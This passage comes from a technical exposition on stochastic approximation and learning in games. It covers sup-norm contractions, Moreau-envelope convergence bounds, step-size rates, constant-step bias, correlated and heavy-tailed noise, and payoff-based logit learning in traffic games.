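The argument works in any norm, including the sup norm.

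*Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) uses a general version of the method, which requires a bounded process and a function that decreases along every solution of the mean dynamics except at rest points. All limit points of the noisy process then belong to a connected set of these rest points. For a contraction, the distance to $x^*$ is such a function and $x^*$ is the only rest point, so the process converges to $x^*$.

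Convergence is weaker with constant steps than with shrinking ones. *On The Convergence of a Nash Seeking Algorithm* (2012) compares them for a rule that players use to search for an equilibrium when their payoffs depend on a random state. With shrinking steps, the process converges with probability one to a trajectory of the corresponding differential equation, but with a constant step it does so only in distribution, as the step size goes to zero.

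### Replacing the squared sup norm

The differential-equation method shows that the process converges but does not bound the error after a given number of steps. To get a bound, one can track the expected squared error directly. In the Euclidean norm this is straightforward. The damped step shrinks the error, and the cross term between the error and the noise averages to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_{k+1} - x^*\|^2 \le \big(1 - \alpha_k(1-q)\big)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x_k - x^*\|^2 + \alpha_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\|w_k\|^2.$$

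The contraction removes an amount of order $\alpha_k$ and the noise adds only one of order $\alpha_k^2$, so the contraction outweighs the noise when the steps are small.

This argument fails in the sup norm, which the row-sum test uses, because the squared sup norm has kinks. Suppose the current error is $(1, 1)$ and the noise is $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ with equal probability. Either shock raises one coordinate to $1 + \alpha$, so the squared sup norm rises from 1 to $1 + 2\alpha + \alpha^2$. The noise averages to zero but still adds $2\alpha$, while the contraction may remove only about $2\alpha(1-q)$. Smaller steps do not help, because both amounts shrink in proportion to $\alpha$.

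Chen, Maguluri and their coauthors solved this problem in 2020 by rounding off the kinks, and Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, give a streamlined version of the proof. They replace half the squared sup norm of an error $e$ with a generalized Moreau envelope,

$$M(e) = \min_u \Big\{ \tfrac12\|u\|_\infty^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\theta}\|e - u\|_s^2 \Big\}.$$

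Here $\|\cdot\|_s$ is a norm whose square is smooth, such as the Euclidean norm, and $\theta > 0$ controls the amount of rounding. The minimisation balances making the sup norm of $u$ small against keeping $u$ close to $e$.

With Euclidean smoothing, the envelope at the error $(1,1)$ equals $1/(2+\theta)$. When $\alpha$ is small, either shock in the example raises it by exactly $\alpha^2/\theta$, so the increase no longer has a term of order $\alpha$. A smaller $\theta$ brings the envelope closer to half the squared sup norm but makes it more sharply curved, so the same noise raises it more.

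### From one step to a bound

Since the envelope is smooth, its change in one step is at most the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\alpha_k \nabla M \cdot (F(x_k) - x_k)}_{\text{drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha_k \nabla M \cdot w_k}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{L\alpha_k^2}{2\theta}\,\|F(x_k) + w_k - x_k\|_s^2}_{\text{curvature}}.$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ is taken at the current error $x_k - x^*$, and $L$ measures how sharply the squared smoothing norm curves.

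The drift is at most $-2\varphi\alpha_k M(x_k - x^*)$, where $\varphi = 1 - qc$. The constant $c$ is at least 1 and measures the mismatch between the envelope and the squared sup norm. It approaches 1 as $\theta$ goes to zero, so a small enough $\theta$ makes $\varphi$ positive. The noise term has mean zero. The curvature term is $\alpha_k^2$ times a constant plus a multiple of the current envelope, and for small steps half of the drift is enough to offset that multiple. This leaves

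$$\mathbb{E}M(x_{k+1}-x^*) \le (1 - \varphi\alpha_k)\,\mathbb{E}M(x_k-x^*) + C\alpha_k^2.$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly and converting back to the original norm gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k - x^*\|^2 \le C_1\prod_{j<k}(1-\varphi\alpha_j) + C_2\sum_{i<k}\alpha_i^2\prod_{i<j<k}(1-\varphi\alpha_j).$$

The product bounds what remains of the initial error. In the sum, each step contributes noise of order $\alpha_i^2$, which all later steps shrink. The same proof works for a contraction in any norm.

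The choice of smoothing norm affects how fast the noise constant grows with the number of payoff estimates, $d$. With Euclidean smoothing, the constant grows in proportion to $d$. Chen and colleagues instead use an $\ell_p$ norm with $p = 4\log d$, which makes it grow only like $\log d$. Ten players with ten actions each have 100 estimates in total, so $\log d$ is about 4.6 while $d$ is 100.

In general, neither the logarithm nor the $1/k$ rate can be improved. For example, if $F = 0$, each coordinate has independent standard normal noise, and the steps are $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$, then each coordinate of $x_k$ is an average of $k$ draws. The largest of the $d$ squared coordinates has expected value of order $(\log d)/k$.

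### Convergence rates

The bound gives different rates for different step sizes:

- With a constant step $\alpha$, the initial error disappears geometrically, but a mean-square error of order $\alpha$ remains.
- With steps $\alpha/(k+h)$, the mean-square error is of order $1/k$ if $\alpha > 1/\varphi$. At $\alpha = 1/\varphi$ the bound is of order $(\log k)/k$, and below that it falls only like $k^{-\varphi\alpha}$.
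- With steps $\alpha/(k+h)^z$ and $z$ between 0 and 1, the mean-square error is of order $1/k^z$ for every positive $\alpha$.

The offset $h$ keeps the early steps small enough for the proof.

The condition on $\alpha$ has a large effect in practice. Consider $F(x) = 0.9x$ in one dimension, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After a million steps, the results are:

| Step size in round $k$ | Share of the initial error left | Standard deviation due to noise |
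|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 0 | $0.22\sigma$ |
| $1/k$ | 0.235 | $0.35\sigma$ |
| $10/(k+9)$ | 0.000009 | $0.010\sigma$ |
| $1/k^{0.7}$ | about $10^{-9}$ | $0.018\sigma$ |

With steps $1/k$, almost a quarter of the initial error remains after a million updates. These steps add up to only about 14 units of time in the mean dynamics, and the distance to the fixed point shrinks by about a tenth per unit. Halving the remaining error takes about 1,000 times as many steps, so reducing the initial error to 1% takes about $5 \times 10^{19}$ steps. Early noise also fades slowly. After a million steps, more than half of the variance comes from the shock in the first round.

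Multiplying the later steps by ten solves the problem. With steps $10/(k+9)$, the result after $n$ updates is exactly

$$x_n = \frac{9x_0 + 10(w_1 + \cdots + w_n)}{n+9},$$

where $w_k$ is the shock in round $k$. All shocks now have equal weight, and the mean-square error falls like $1/n$. In this example any $\alpha$ above 5 gives that rate, while the general theorem requires more than 10 because $\varphi$ is less than $1 - q = 0.1$.

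Chen and colleagues recommend steps $\alpha/(k+h)$ with a large $\alpha$ if the modulus is known, and otherwise steps with $z < 1$, which give slower convergence in theory but are less sensitive to $\alpha$. The row-sum test gives an upper bound on the modulus, which is safe to use when setting $\alpha$ because the required $\alpha$ is lower if the true modulus is smaller. Averaging the iterates also reduces the need for tuning. Chen and Maguluri note that the average can reach the optimal $1/k$ rate in the long run even when the steps shrink more slowly than $1/k$.

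### What "converges in expectation" can mean

A statement that learning "converges in expectation" may mean that the expected position $\mathbb{E}[x_k]$ goes to $x^*$, or that the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}\|x_k - x^*\|^2$ goes to zero. The latter is convergence in mean square, which is what the Moreau-envelope proof establishes. In the Euclidean norm, the two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k - x^*\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[x_k] - x^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x_k - \mathbb{E}[x_k]\|^2.$$

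The terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Mean-square convergence requires both to vanish, so it implies that the expected position converges, but the converse does not hold.

In the matching game, suppose that learning settles at left-left or right-right with equal probability. Each player's expected probability of choosing left then stays at 1/2, and the even mixture is itself an equilibrium. The expected position therefore converges to this equilibrium even though play is never near it. Each player's actual probability of choosing left is always 0 or 1, so its squared distance from 1/2 stays at 1/4.

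Even with a contraction, the expected position can converge without play converging. In the example with $F(x) = 0.9x$ and a constant step of 0.01, the expected position goes to 0, but individual runs keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of $0.22\sigma$.

Almost-sure convergence means that, with probability one, the sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from a single run converges to $x^*$. Mean-square convergence does not imply it. Suppose $x_k$ equals 1 with probability $1/k$, independently each round, and 0 otherwise. The expected squared distance from 0 is $1/k$, which goes to zero. But $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ is infinite, so with probability one the sequence returns to 1 infinitely often.

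On a bounded set, such as the set of mixed strategies in a finite game, almost-sure convergence implies mean-square convergence because rare large errors cannot dominate the average. On an unbounded set, the implication can fail. If $F = 0$ and the steps are $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$, then $x_k$ is the average of independent shocks. If these shocks have mean zero but infinite variance, $x_k$ still converges almost surely to 0 by the law of large numbers, but its mean-square error is infinite at every step.

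The classical condition that the squared steps have a finite sum is for almost-sure convergence. Steps of $1/\sqrt{k}$ violate it, but the bound above still gives a mean-square error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. Chen and Maguluri add that later work has relaxed the condition for almost-sure convergence as well.

A mean-square bound also gives only weak control over rare large errors. If the mean-square error is 0.0001, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the error exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 1%. Chen and Maguluri report a much stronger result for suitable $\alpha/(k+h)$ steps and additive noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the squared error stays below a bound of order $\log(1/\delta)/k$, up to factors logarithmic in $k$, in all later rounds at once.

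### Bias under a constant step

With a constant step, $x_k$ does not converge to a point, but Zhang and colleagues prove that for a contraction and a small enough step, its distribution converges geometrically to a unique limit. The limiting distribution has a spread of order $\sqrt\alpha$, and its mean usually differs from $x^*$.

In one dimension, with a smooth $F$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the bias comes from the curvature of $F$. In the long run, the average of $F(x) - x$ must be zero. Since $F$ is curved, its average over the fluctuations differs from its value at the average position, and the mean must shift to compensate. For small $\alpha$, the shift is approximately

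$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2 F''(x^*)}{4\,(1 - F'(x^*))^2}.$$

For $F(x) = \cos x$ with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bias is about $-0.0007$, far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.055. The bias is zero when $F$ is linear and the noise is independent.

Allmeier and Gast (2024) prove in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* that the bias is of order $\alpha$ under broader conditions. The noise may be correlated over time, and its distribution may depend on $x_k$, as it does when players' strategies affect what they observe. All the functions involved must be four times differentiable, and the mean dynamics must converge to a single stable point.

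If $F$ has a kink at its fixed point, the bias can be of order $\sqrt\alpha$, as with clipping at a boundary. Zhang and colleagues give the example $F(x) = -|x|/2$, with fixed point 0. The mean dynamics pull $x$ back at rate $1.5x$ from the positive side but only $0.5|x|$ from the negative side, so the process spends more time below zero. With standard normal noise, the bias is about $-0.34\sqrt\alpha$, or $-0.034$ at $\alpha = 0.01$. Logit response is smooth at every finite $\beta$, but operators that take a maximum over actions have a kink wherever two actions tie for the maximum.

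Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, find this distinction in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. If every state has a unique best action, the operator is smooth near its fixed point. The error divided by $\sqrt\alpha$ is then approximately normal, and the approximation improves at rate $\sqrt\alpha$. If some states have tied best actions, the bias can be of order $\sqrt\alpha$.

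Averaging the iterates removes the variance in the long run but not the bias. Extrapolation can remove most of the bias by combining two runs with different steps. Let $\bar x_\alpha$ and $\bar x_{2\alpha}$ be the long-run averages with steps $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. If the bias is proportional to $\alpha$ at leading order, it is twice as large in the second run, so

$$2\bar x_\alpha - \bar x_{2\alpha}$$

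cancels it. Allmeier and Gast find that a bias of order $\alpha^2$ remains. A bias proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$ requires different weights, $(\sqrt2\,\bar x_\alpha - \bar x_{2\alpha})/(\sqrt2-1)$. Zhang and Xie propose a scheme for Q-learning that cancels the leading bias without knowing whether there are ties.

### Correlated noise

Shocks in a game often persist. In a Cournot market, for example, demand may stay high or low for several rounds. A common model is Markovian noise, in which the current state of a Markov chain, such as high or low demand, determines the distribution of the next state.

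The proof then needs a new argument for the noise term, which no longer averages to zero because the current state is correlated with recent states that have already influenced $x_k$. The new argument compares the current noise with the iterate from $m$ rounds earlier. If $m$ is large enough, the chain's current state is almost independent of its state at that time, so the noise is nearly unbiased given the old iterate. The iterate moves only by an amount of order $m\alpha$ in those $m$ rounds.

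The required $m$ grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks. If demand keeps its current level with probability 0.9 each round, the chain comes within 0.01 of its long-run distribution after 18 rounds and within 0.001 after 28. Chen and Maguluri show that, with a small constant step, the mean-square error is of order $\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$ instead of $\alpha$.

The chain's transition probabilities may also depend on the players' current strategies. Existing methods can often handle this if the probabilities change gradually with the strategies. Best-response play is harder to handle because a tiny change in a player's estimates can switch that player's action and abruptly change the distribution of future states. Chen and Maguluri list a general theory for such cases as an open problem.

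Convergence slows when correlations between shocks decay slowly. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) studies strongly monotone operators, for which a suitable gradient step is a Euclidean contraction. If the covariance between shocks $h$ rounds apart falls like $h^{-\delta}$, the paper's error bound falls like $k^{-\delta}$.

### Heavy-tailed noise

When the noise has infinite variance, mean-square bounds are unavailable. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* shows that if the noise has finite moments only up to order $p$, the error can be bounded only in moments up to that order. Almost-sure convergence is still possible, and *Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) characterises the step sizes for which it holds when the noise has a finite moment of some order $p > 1$.

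Bounded noise can also cause large errors if it multiplies the current state. Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2026), in *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise*, distinguish between noisy operators that never increase distances and those that sometimes do, even though their average is a contraction. With steps of order $1/k$ and bounded noise, if the noisy operator never increases distances, the squared error exceeds a bound proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. If it sometimes does, the bound involves a higher power of $\log(1/\delta)$, so large errors are more likely. In that case, steps that shrink more slowly than $1/k$ make the tails even heavier. Worst-case examples in the paper show that this difference is unavoidable.

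### Two time scales

Some learning rules update two sets of variables at different speeds:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k\big(f(x_k, y_k) - x_k + \text{noise}\big), \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \beta_k\big(g(x_k, y_k) - y_k + \text{noise}\big),$$

where $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ goes to zero. From the perspective of the fast variable $x$, the slow variable $y$ is almost constant, so $x$ settles near the fixed point $x^*(y)$ of $f(\cdot, y)$. The slow variable then behaves as if $x$ were always at that point. Convergence therefore requires $f$ to be a contraction in $x$ for each fixed $y$, and $g(x^*(y), y)$ to be a contraction in $y$. The joint map need not be a contraction.

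For example, let $f = 0.5x + y$ and $g = 2y - 0.75x$. For a fixed $y$, the fast variable $x$ settles at $x^*(y) = 2y$, and substituting this into $g$ gives $0.5y$. Both conditions hold with modulus 1/2. But if both variables move at the same speed, the mean dynamics spiral away from the fixed point at zero. The dynamics converge only if $x$ moves more than twice as fast as $y$.

Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions*, combine the Moreau envelope with a treatment of Markovian noise. Their mean-square bound is of order

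$$\alpha_k + \frac{\beta_k^2}{\alpha_k^2}.$$

The first term comes from noise in the fast variable, and the second from its lag behind the moving target $x^*(y_k)$. With $\beta_k$ of order $1/k$, the two terms balance when $\alpha_k$ is of order $k^{-2/3}$, and the convergence rate is then also $k^{-2/3}$. If the slow update has no noise of its own, the rate improves to $1/k$. *$O(1/k)$ Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) obtains $1/k$ even with noise in both updates, if each noise term has mean zero given the past. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) requires only that the slow map not increase distances.

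Chandak and colleagues apply their result to strongly monotone games in which shared linear constraints link the players' choices, such as a cap on the firms' total output. Their algorithm learns a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice within the constraints. The algorithm's mean-square error falls like $k^{-2/3}$.

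## Learners who observe only their own payoffs

The stochastic approximations of the previous section update every coordinate in every round. Real players often cannot do that. For example, a driver who takes the motorway learns nothing about the back road that day. Cominetti and colleagues analyse a learning rule in which each player sees only the payoff of the action they chose. The players need not know the game's payoffs, the number of opponents or what those opponents do.

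### One estimate at a time

Player $i$ keeps an estimate $z_i(a)$ of the payoff of each action $a$ and chooses an action by the logit rule, with probabilities $p_i(a)$ proportional to $e^{\beta_i z_i(a)}$. After receiving a payoff $g$, the player revises only the estimate for the action just played:

$$z_i(a) \leftarrow z_i(a) + \alpha_k\big(g - z_i(a)\big).$$

Suppose a driver expects 20 minutes on the motorway and 25 on the back road, takes the back road and arrives in 21. With $\alpha_k = 0.1$, the estimate for the back road falls to 24.6 minutes, and the estimate for the motorway stays at 20.

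Other rules for this setting estimate the payoffs of the actions the learner did not play. Some divide the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action and record zero for the rest, which gives an unbiased estimate of every action's payoff. The division adds noise, because a payoff of 1 from an action with probability 0.01 becomes 100. The rule of Cominetti and colleagues avoids this division but updates rarely played actions more slowly.

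The mean dynamics show how much more slowly. Let $F$ be the operator from the section on logit response, which replaces each estimate with the action's expected payoff given the opponents' current choice probabilities. In any round, player $i$ chooses $a$ with probability $p_i(a)$. Since players randomise independently, the expected payoff is then $F_{ia}(z)$. With probability $1 - p_i(a)$, the estimate does not move. The expected change is therefore $\alpha_k\,p_i(a)(F_{ia}(z) - z_i(a))$, and the mean dynamics are

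$$\frac{dz_i(a)}{dt} = p_i(a)\,\big(F_{ia}(z) - z_i(a)\big).$$

Each estimate moves towards its target at a speed equal to the probability of its action. Logit probabilities are always positive, so the rest points are exactly the fixed points of $F$, and the choice probabilities there form a quantal response equilibrium. The speeds differ between actions and change as the players learn.

### Why the largest error shrinks at any speeds

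Cominetti and colleagues prove that if $F$ is a sup-norm contraction, the process converges almost surely to its fixed point $z^*$. The proof follows the largest error, $E = \|z - z^*\|_\infty$. Suppose that at some moment the largest error belongs to action $a$ of player $i$, and that the estimate is too high, so $z_i(a) = z_i^*(a) + E$. Because $F$ is a contraction with modulus $q$, the target is at most $z_i^*(a) + qE$. Hence

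$$\frac{dz_i(a)}{dt} \le p_i(a)\,(qE - E) = -p_i(a)(1-q)E.$$

If the estimate is too low, the same argument shows that it rises at least this fast. The largest error therefore always shrinks, whichever coordinate has it and however fast the other coordinates move.

It remains to show that the speed cannot fall to zero. If all payoffs and initial estimates lie in an interval of length $R$, the estimates stay in it, and a player with $n$ actions chooses each one with probability at least

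$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{\beta_i R}}.$$

Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest such value over the players. Then $E$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-p_{\min}(1-q)t}$, so the noisy process converges almost surely under the classical step-size conditions, by the differential-equation method. The estimates are bounded, so they also converge in mean square.

The theorem requires only the contraction, so it holds under the condition derived earlier, $\omega\theta < 2$, which is weaker than the paper's own condition.

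### Two contractions that fail at unequal speeds

A contraction in another norm may not survive unequal speeds. Let $F(x) = Jx$ with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -1 \\ 1 & -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ are about 0.47 and $-0.17$, so its spectral radius is 0.47 and $F$ is a contraction in some norm. If both coordinates move at the same speed, the mean dynamics converge to zero. If the first moves $s$ times as fast as the second, they become

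$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = s\,(0.2x_1 - x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - 1.9x_2.$$

The first coordinate would move away from zero on its own, and only the second coordinate's reaction pulls it back. When $s$ exceeds 9.5, that reaction comes too late to keep the path from spiraling outward. At $s = 10$ the eigenvalues are about $0.05 \pm 2.49i$, so the path's distance from zero grows by about 13% per turn.

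A Euclidean contraction is safer only when the speeds are constant. If coordinate $i$ moves at a fixed speed $s_i$, the weighted sum of squared errors $\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2/s_i$ decreases along every path. If the speeds change, this measure of distance changes too.

For example, let $F$ rotate the plane by 45 degrees and shrink it by a factor of 0.9:

$$F(x) = \big(0.636\,(x_1 - x_2),\; 0.636\,(x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

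If the coordinates take long turns updating, the error grows, although updating both together would shrink it by 10% each round. While $x_2$ stays fixed, repeated updates take $x_1$ to about $-1.75\,x_2$. Then, while $x_1$ stays fixed, $x_2$ goes to about $1.75\,x_1$. Starting with $x_2 = 1$, the successive values are $-1.75$, $-3.06$, $5.36$ and so on.

The shapes of the two kinds of ball explain the difference. Updating only the first coordinate moves the point $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.636, 1)$, which lies outside the unit circle. A sup-norm ball is a box. If $F$ is a sup-norm contraction, each updated coordinate lands strictly within its range in the box around $x^*$, whether or not the others move. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Stability of Asynchronous Iterative Processes*, showed that nested sets of this kind are close to necessary. If an iteration is stable and converges under every order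 in which each update occurs infinitely often, there must be a nested family of sets around the fixed point such that no single update moves a point out of any of them.

In both examples, a coordinate affects its own target. This cannot happen with payoff estimates, because the expected payoff of each of a player's actions depends only on the opponents' choices. Unequal adjustment speeds can still cause instability without such feedback, as they do in Hefti's three-player game.

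### Players who update on their own schedules

Speeds also differ when players revise at different intervals, as when one firm changes its output daily and another monthly. In *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) give a three-player game in which gradient play with small steps converges if everyone updates every round but diverges if the first player updates twice as often as the other two.

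Weighted diagonal dominance rules this out. Under that condition, Wang and colleagues prove that projected gradient play converges as long as every player updates at least once in every $B$ rounds. They track the largest weighted error of any player. With a step size suited to a horizon of $T$ rounds, the squared error at the end is of order

$$\frac{B^3\ln(T/B)}{T}.$$

Doubling the longest permitted gap between updates therefore makes this bound roughly eight times as large.

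*Convergence of Asynchronous Matrix Iterations Subject to Diagonal Dominance* cites a 1969 result of Chazan and Miranker that asynchronous iteration of a linear map converges if the map is a sup-norm contraction. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, extended the principle to nonlinear maps with noise. The coordinates may be updated on any schedule and use outdated values of one another, provided that they eventually discard old values and that each coordinate's own step sizes satisfy the classical conditions. No coordinate needs a well-defined long-run frequency of updates.

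As stated, this theorem does not cover the payoff-based rule. It assumes that the coordinates to update are chosen before the noise occurs, but in a game each player's choice of action is part of the noise that other players face. Cominetti and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the mean dynamics.

### The traffic game

In the main application of Cominetti and colleagues, $N$ drivers each choose one of several parallel routes between the same two places every day. The travel time on a route depends on how many drivers take it, and $\delta$ is the largest delay that one additional driver can cause. A driver's payoff is minus their travel time.

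A driver's expected time on route $r$ depends on the others only through their probabilities of choosing $r$. Raising one opponent's probability by a small amount adds at most $\delta$ times that amount. The probability itself changes by at most $\beta_j/2$ times the largest change in that opponent's estimates. Adding over the opponents gives a modulus of $\omega\delta/2$, where $\omega$ is again the largest sum of opponents' inverse temperatures, so learning converges almost surely if

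$$\omega\delta < 2.$$

For identical drivers this means $\beta\delta < 2/(N-1)$, which is 0.2 with 11 drivers. If each additional driver adds at most one minute of travel time, the condition requires $\beta$ to be below 0.2 per minute. At $\beta = 0.2$, a driver who believes that one of two routes is five minutes faster still chooses the slower one 27% of the time.

The equilibrium is unique over a much wider range. Cominetti and colleagues prove that identical drivers have only one equilibrium whenever $\beta\delta < 2$, for any $N$. For 11 drivers, this limit is ten times the other limit. At $\beta = 2$ per minute, the same driver almost never takes the slower route.

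The condition $\beta\delta < 2$ does not depend on the number of drivers because the proof compares two drivers. Drivers $i$ and $j$ face the same $N-2$ other drivers. Their expected times on a route differ only because $i$ faces $j$ and $j$ faces $i$, so the difference is at most $\delta$ times the gap between their probabilities of using that route. This difference is therefore at most $\beta\delta/2$ times the largest gap between their estimates. In equilibrium the estimates equal the expected times, so the largest gap is at most $\beta\delta/2$ times itself. If $\beta\delta < 2$, the gap must be zero, and all drivers behave alike.

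There is also only one equilibrium in which all drivers behave alike. Suppose there were two, and consider the routes that are slower in the second. Travel times rise with traffic, so each of these routes must have more drivers in the second. But logit drivers move away from a group of routes when every route in it becomes slower and no other route does, so the group must also have fewer drivers in total, which is a contradiction.

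### Overshooting and the gap between the thresholds

Two identical routes show why the thresholds differ. Suppose each additional driver adds exactly $\delta$ to the travel time. Let $d_i$ be driver $i$'s probability of taking the first route minus that of taking the second. The logit response to the other drivers is

$$-\tanh\Big(\frac{\beta\delta}{2}\sum_{j\ne i} d_j\Big).$$

Near an even split, the slope with respect to each opponent is $-\beta\delta/2$. As in the Cournot game, all slopes are equal and negative, so full replacement multiplies a deviation common to all drivers by $-(N-1)\beta\delta/2$ and differences between drivers by $+\beta\delta/2$.

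With 11 drivers and $\beta\delta = 1$, these factors are $-5$ and $0.5$. If all drivers slightly favour the first route in one round, they favour the second about five times as strongly in the next. Full replacement ends in a cycle in which nearly all drivers switch routes together every day, so $F$ is not a contraction in any metric, and no contraction argument can work with a limit above $2/(N-1)$.

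Small steps prevent the overshooting. At the even split, every action has speed 1/2. In the mean dynamics, shared deviations therefore shrink at rate $(1+5)/2 = 3$ and differences between drivers shrink at rate $(1-0.5)/2 = 0.25$, so the equilibrium is locally stable. The differences stop shrinking only when $\beta\delta$ reaches 2, which is also where the uniqueness proof fails.

Cominetti and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is locally stable for identical drivers on any set of parallel routes when $\beta\delta < 2$. In their extensive simulations, the mean dynamics always reached the equilibrium in this range, and they conjecture that the dynamics converge to it from every starting point. Local stability does not prove this conjecture, so for 11 drivers with $\beta\delta$ between 0.2 and 2, they have proved that there is a single equilibrium but not that learning almost surely converges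 to it.

### Counting how often each action was played

Bravo (2011), in *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, changes only the step size. When a player tries an action for the $m$-th time, the step is $1/m$ instead of $1/k$ for round $k$. Each estimate is then essentially the average of all payoffs received from that action. If $\lambda_i(a)$ is the fraction of rounds in which player $i$ has chosen $a$, the mean dynamics become

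$$\frac{dz_i(a)}{dt} = \frac{p_i(a)}{\lambda_i(a)}\big(F_{ia}(z) - z_i(a)\big), \qquad \frac{d\lambda_i(a)}{dt} = p_i(a) - \lambda_i(a).$$

A rarely chosen action gets larger steps to compensate for the missing updates. If the choice probabilities converge, the actions' frequencies approach them and every speed approaches 1. *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays* (2023) proves that the coordinates' speeds also become equal in the limit for a broader class of processes.

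The original rule can be very slow with steps $1/k$. If opponents' play has settled and a player chooses an action with probability 0.12, as a logit player with $\beta = 2$ does when the action is worse by 1, the error in the player's estimate of that action's payoff falls on average like $k^{-0.12}$. Halving the error then takes about 340 times as many rounds. Bravo proves that when $2\omega\theta < 1$, errors under the adjusted rule fall at nearly the rate $k^{-1/2}$. In a three-action example resembling rock-paper-scissors, errors under the original rule fall roughly like $k^{-0.3}$, so cutting them tenfold takes well over 1,000 times as many rounds, against about 100 times under the adjusted rule. Larger steps would also speed up the original rule, but the players would have to know how large to make them.

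Bravo's convergence theorem also requires a sup-norm contraction, so it guarantees almost-sure convergence in the traffic game only when $\omega\delta < 2$. Beyond this bound, Bravo shows that the adjusted process has a positive probability of coming arbitrarily close to any rest point, no matter how long it has already run. For identical drivers with $\beta\delta < 1$, the unique equilibrium is locally stable under the adjusted dynamics, so the process converges to it with positive probability. That probability might be small, and the theorem does not describe the remaining runs.

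For 11 identical drivers, the results are:

| $\beta\delta$ | Original rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Converges almost surely | Converges almost surely |
| 0.2 to 1 | Unique equilibrium is locally stable | Converges with positive probability |
| 1 to 2 | Unique equilibrium is locally stable | No convergence theorem |

Perkins and Leslie (2011), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions*, handle separate counters more generally. They let the speeds vary arbitrarily between a positive minimum and 1, and prove convergence to any set that attracts all the resulting paths. To apply their result, one must show that the equilibrium attracts every path. The argument about the largest error shows this for a sup-norm contraction, but this step is missing for the traffic game.

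### Two drivers above the threshold

Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, return to the original rule with two drivers and two routes. For $N = 2$ the limits $2/(N-1)$ and 2 coincide, so there is no gap to close, and the new results concern higher values of $\beta$. Let $D$ be the sum of the delays that a second driver causes on the two routes, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the drivers' probabilities of taking the first route. An equilibrium is stable exactly when

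$$\beta_1\beta_2 D^2\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2) < 1.$$

The product of the four probabilities is at most 1/16, so every equilibrium is stable if $\sqrt{\beta_1\beta_2}\,D < 4$. For identical drivers and equal delays $\delta$ on both routes, $D = 2\delta$ and the condition becomes the familiar $\beta\delta < 2$.

At higher values there can be up to three equilibria. When the drivers and routes are identical, the game is the matching game with one driver's route names swapped. The even split is therefore unstable, and in each of the two stable equilibria the drivers favour different routes. Dumett and Cominetti prove that the mean dynamics converge to an equilibrium from almost every starting point, although which one can depend on the starting point.

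Their proof depends on a change of signs. One driver's preference for a route pushes the other driver away from it. If we instead measure the first driver's preference for one route and the second driver's preference for the other, each preference reinforces the other. Systems in which all influences are reinforcing have no attracting cycles. With three drivers, no choice of signs makes every pair opposite, so the proof does not extend to that case.

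These papers therefore do not prove almost-sure convergence for three or more identical drivers when $\beta\delta$ is between $2/(N-1)$ and 2. When $\beta\delta$ is above 2, Dumett and Cominetti's simulations with more drivers and routes still converge to equilibria. Identical drivers separate into clusters whose members have the same estimates. The cluster sizes are the same in every equilibrium the simulations reach, but the paper does not explain why.

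## Batch learning: averaging many rounds before each update

Players who update after every round react to one noisy observation at a time. If they see only their own payoffs, they also update their estimates for popular actions far more often than the rest. Batch learning reduces both problems, because the players average $B$ rounds before each update:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t) + e_t.$$

Here $t$ counts updates instead of rounds, and $e_t$ is the error from estimating $F(x_t)$ with a finite sample. Averaging $B$ independent observations divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt B$, so we assume that the expected size of $e_t$ is at most $s/\sqrt B$, whatever happened in earlier updates.

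### The error floor

Since $F(x^*) = x^*$, the triangle inequality and the contraction property give

$$\|x_{t+1} - x^*\| \le q\,\|x_t - x^*\| + \|e_t\|.$$

Taking expectations and applying this repeatedly produces a geometric series, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_t - x^*\| \le q^t\,\|x_0 - x^*\| + \frac{s}{(1-q)\sqrt B}.$$

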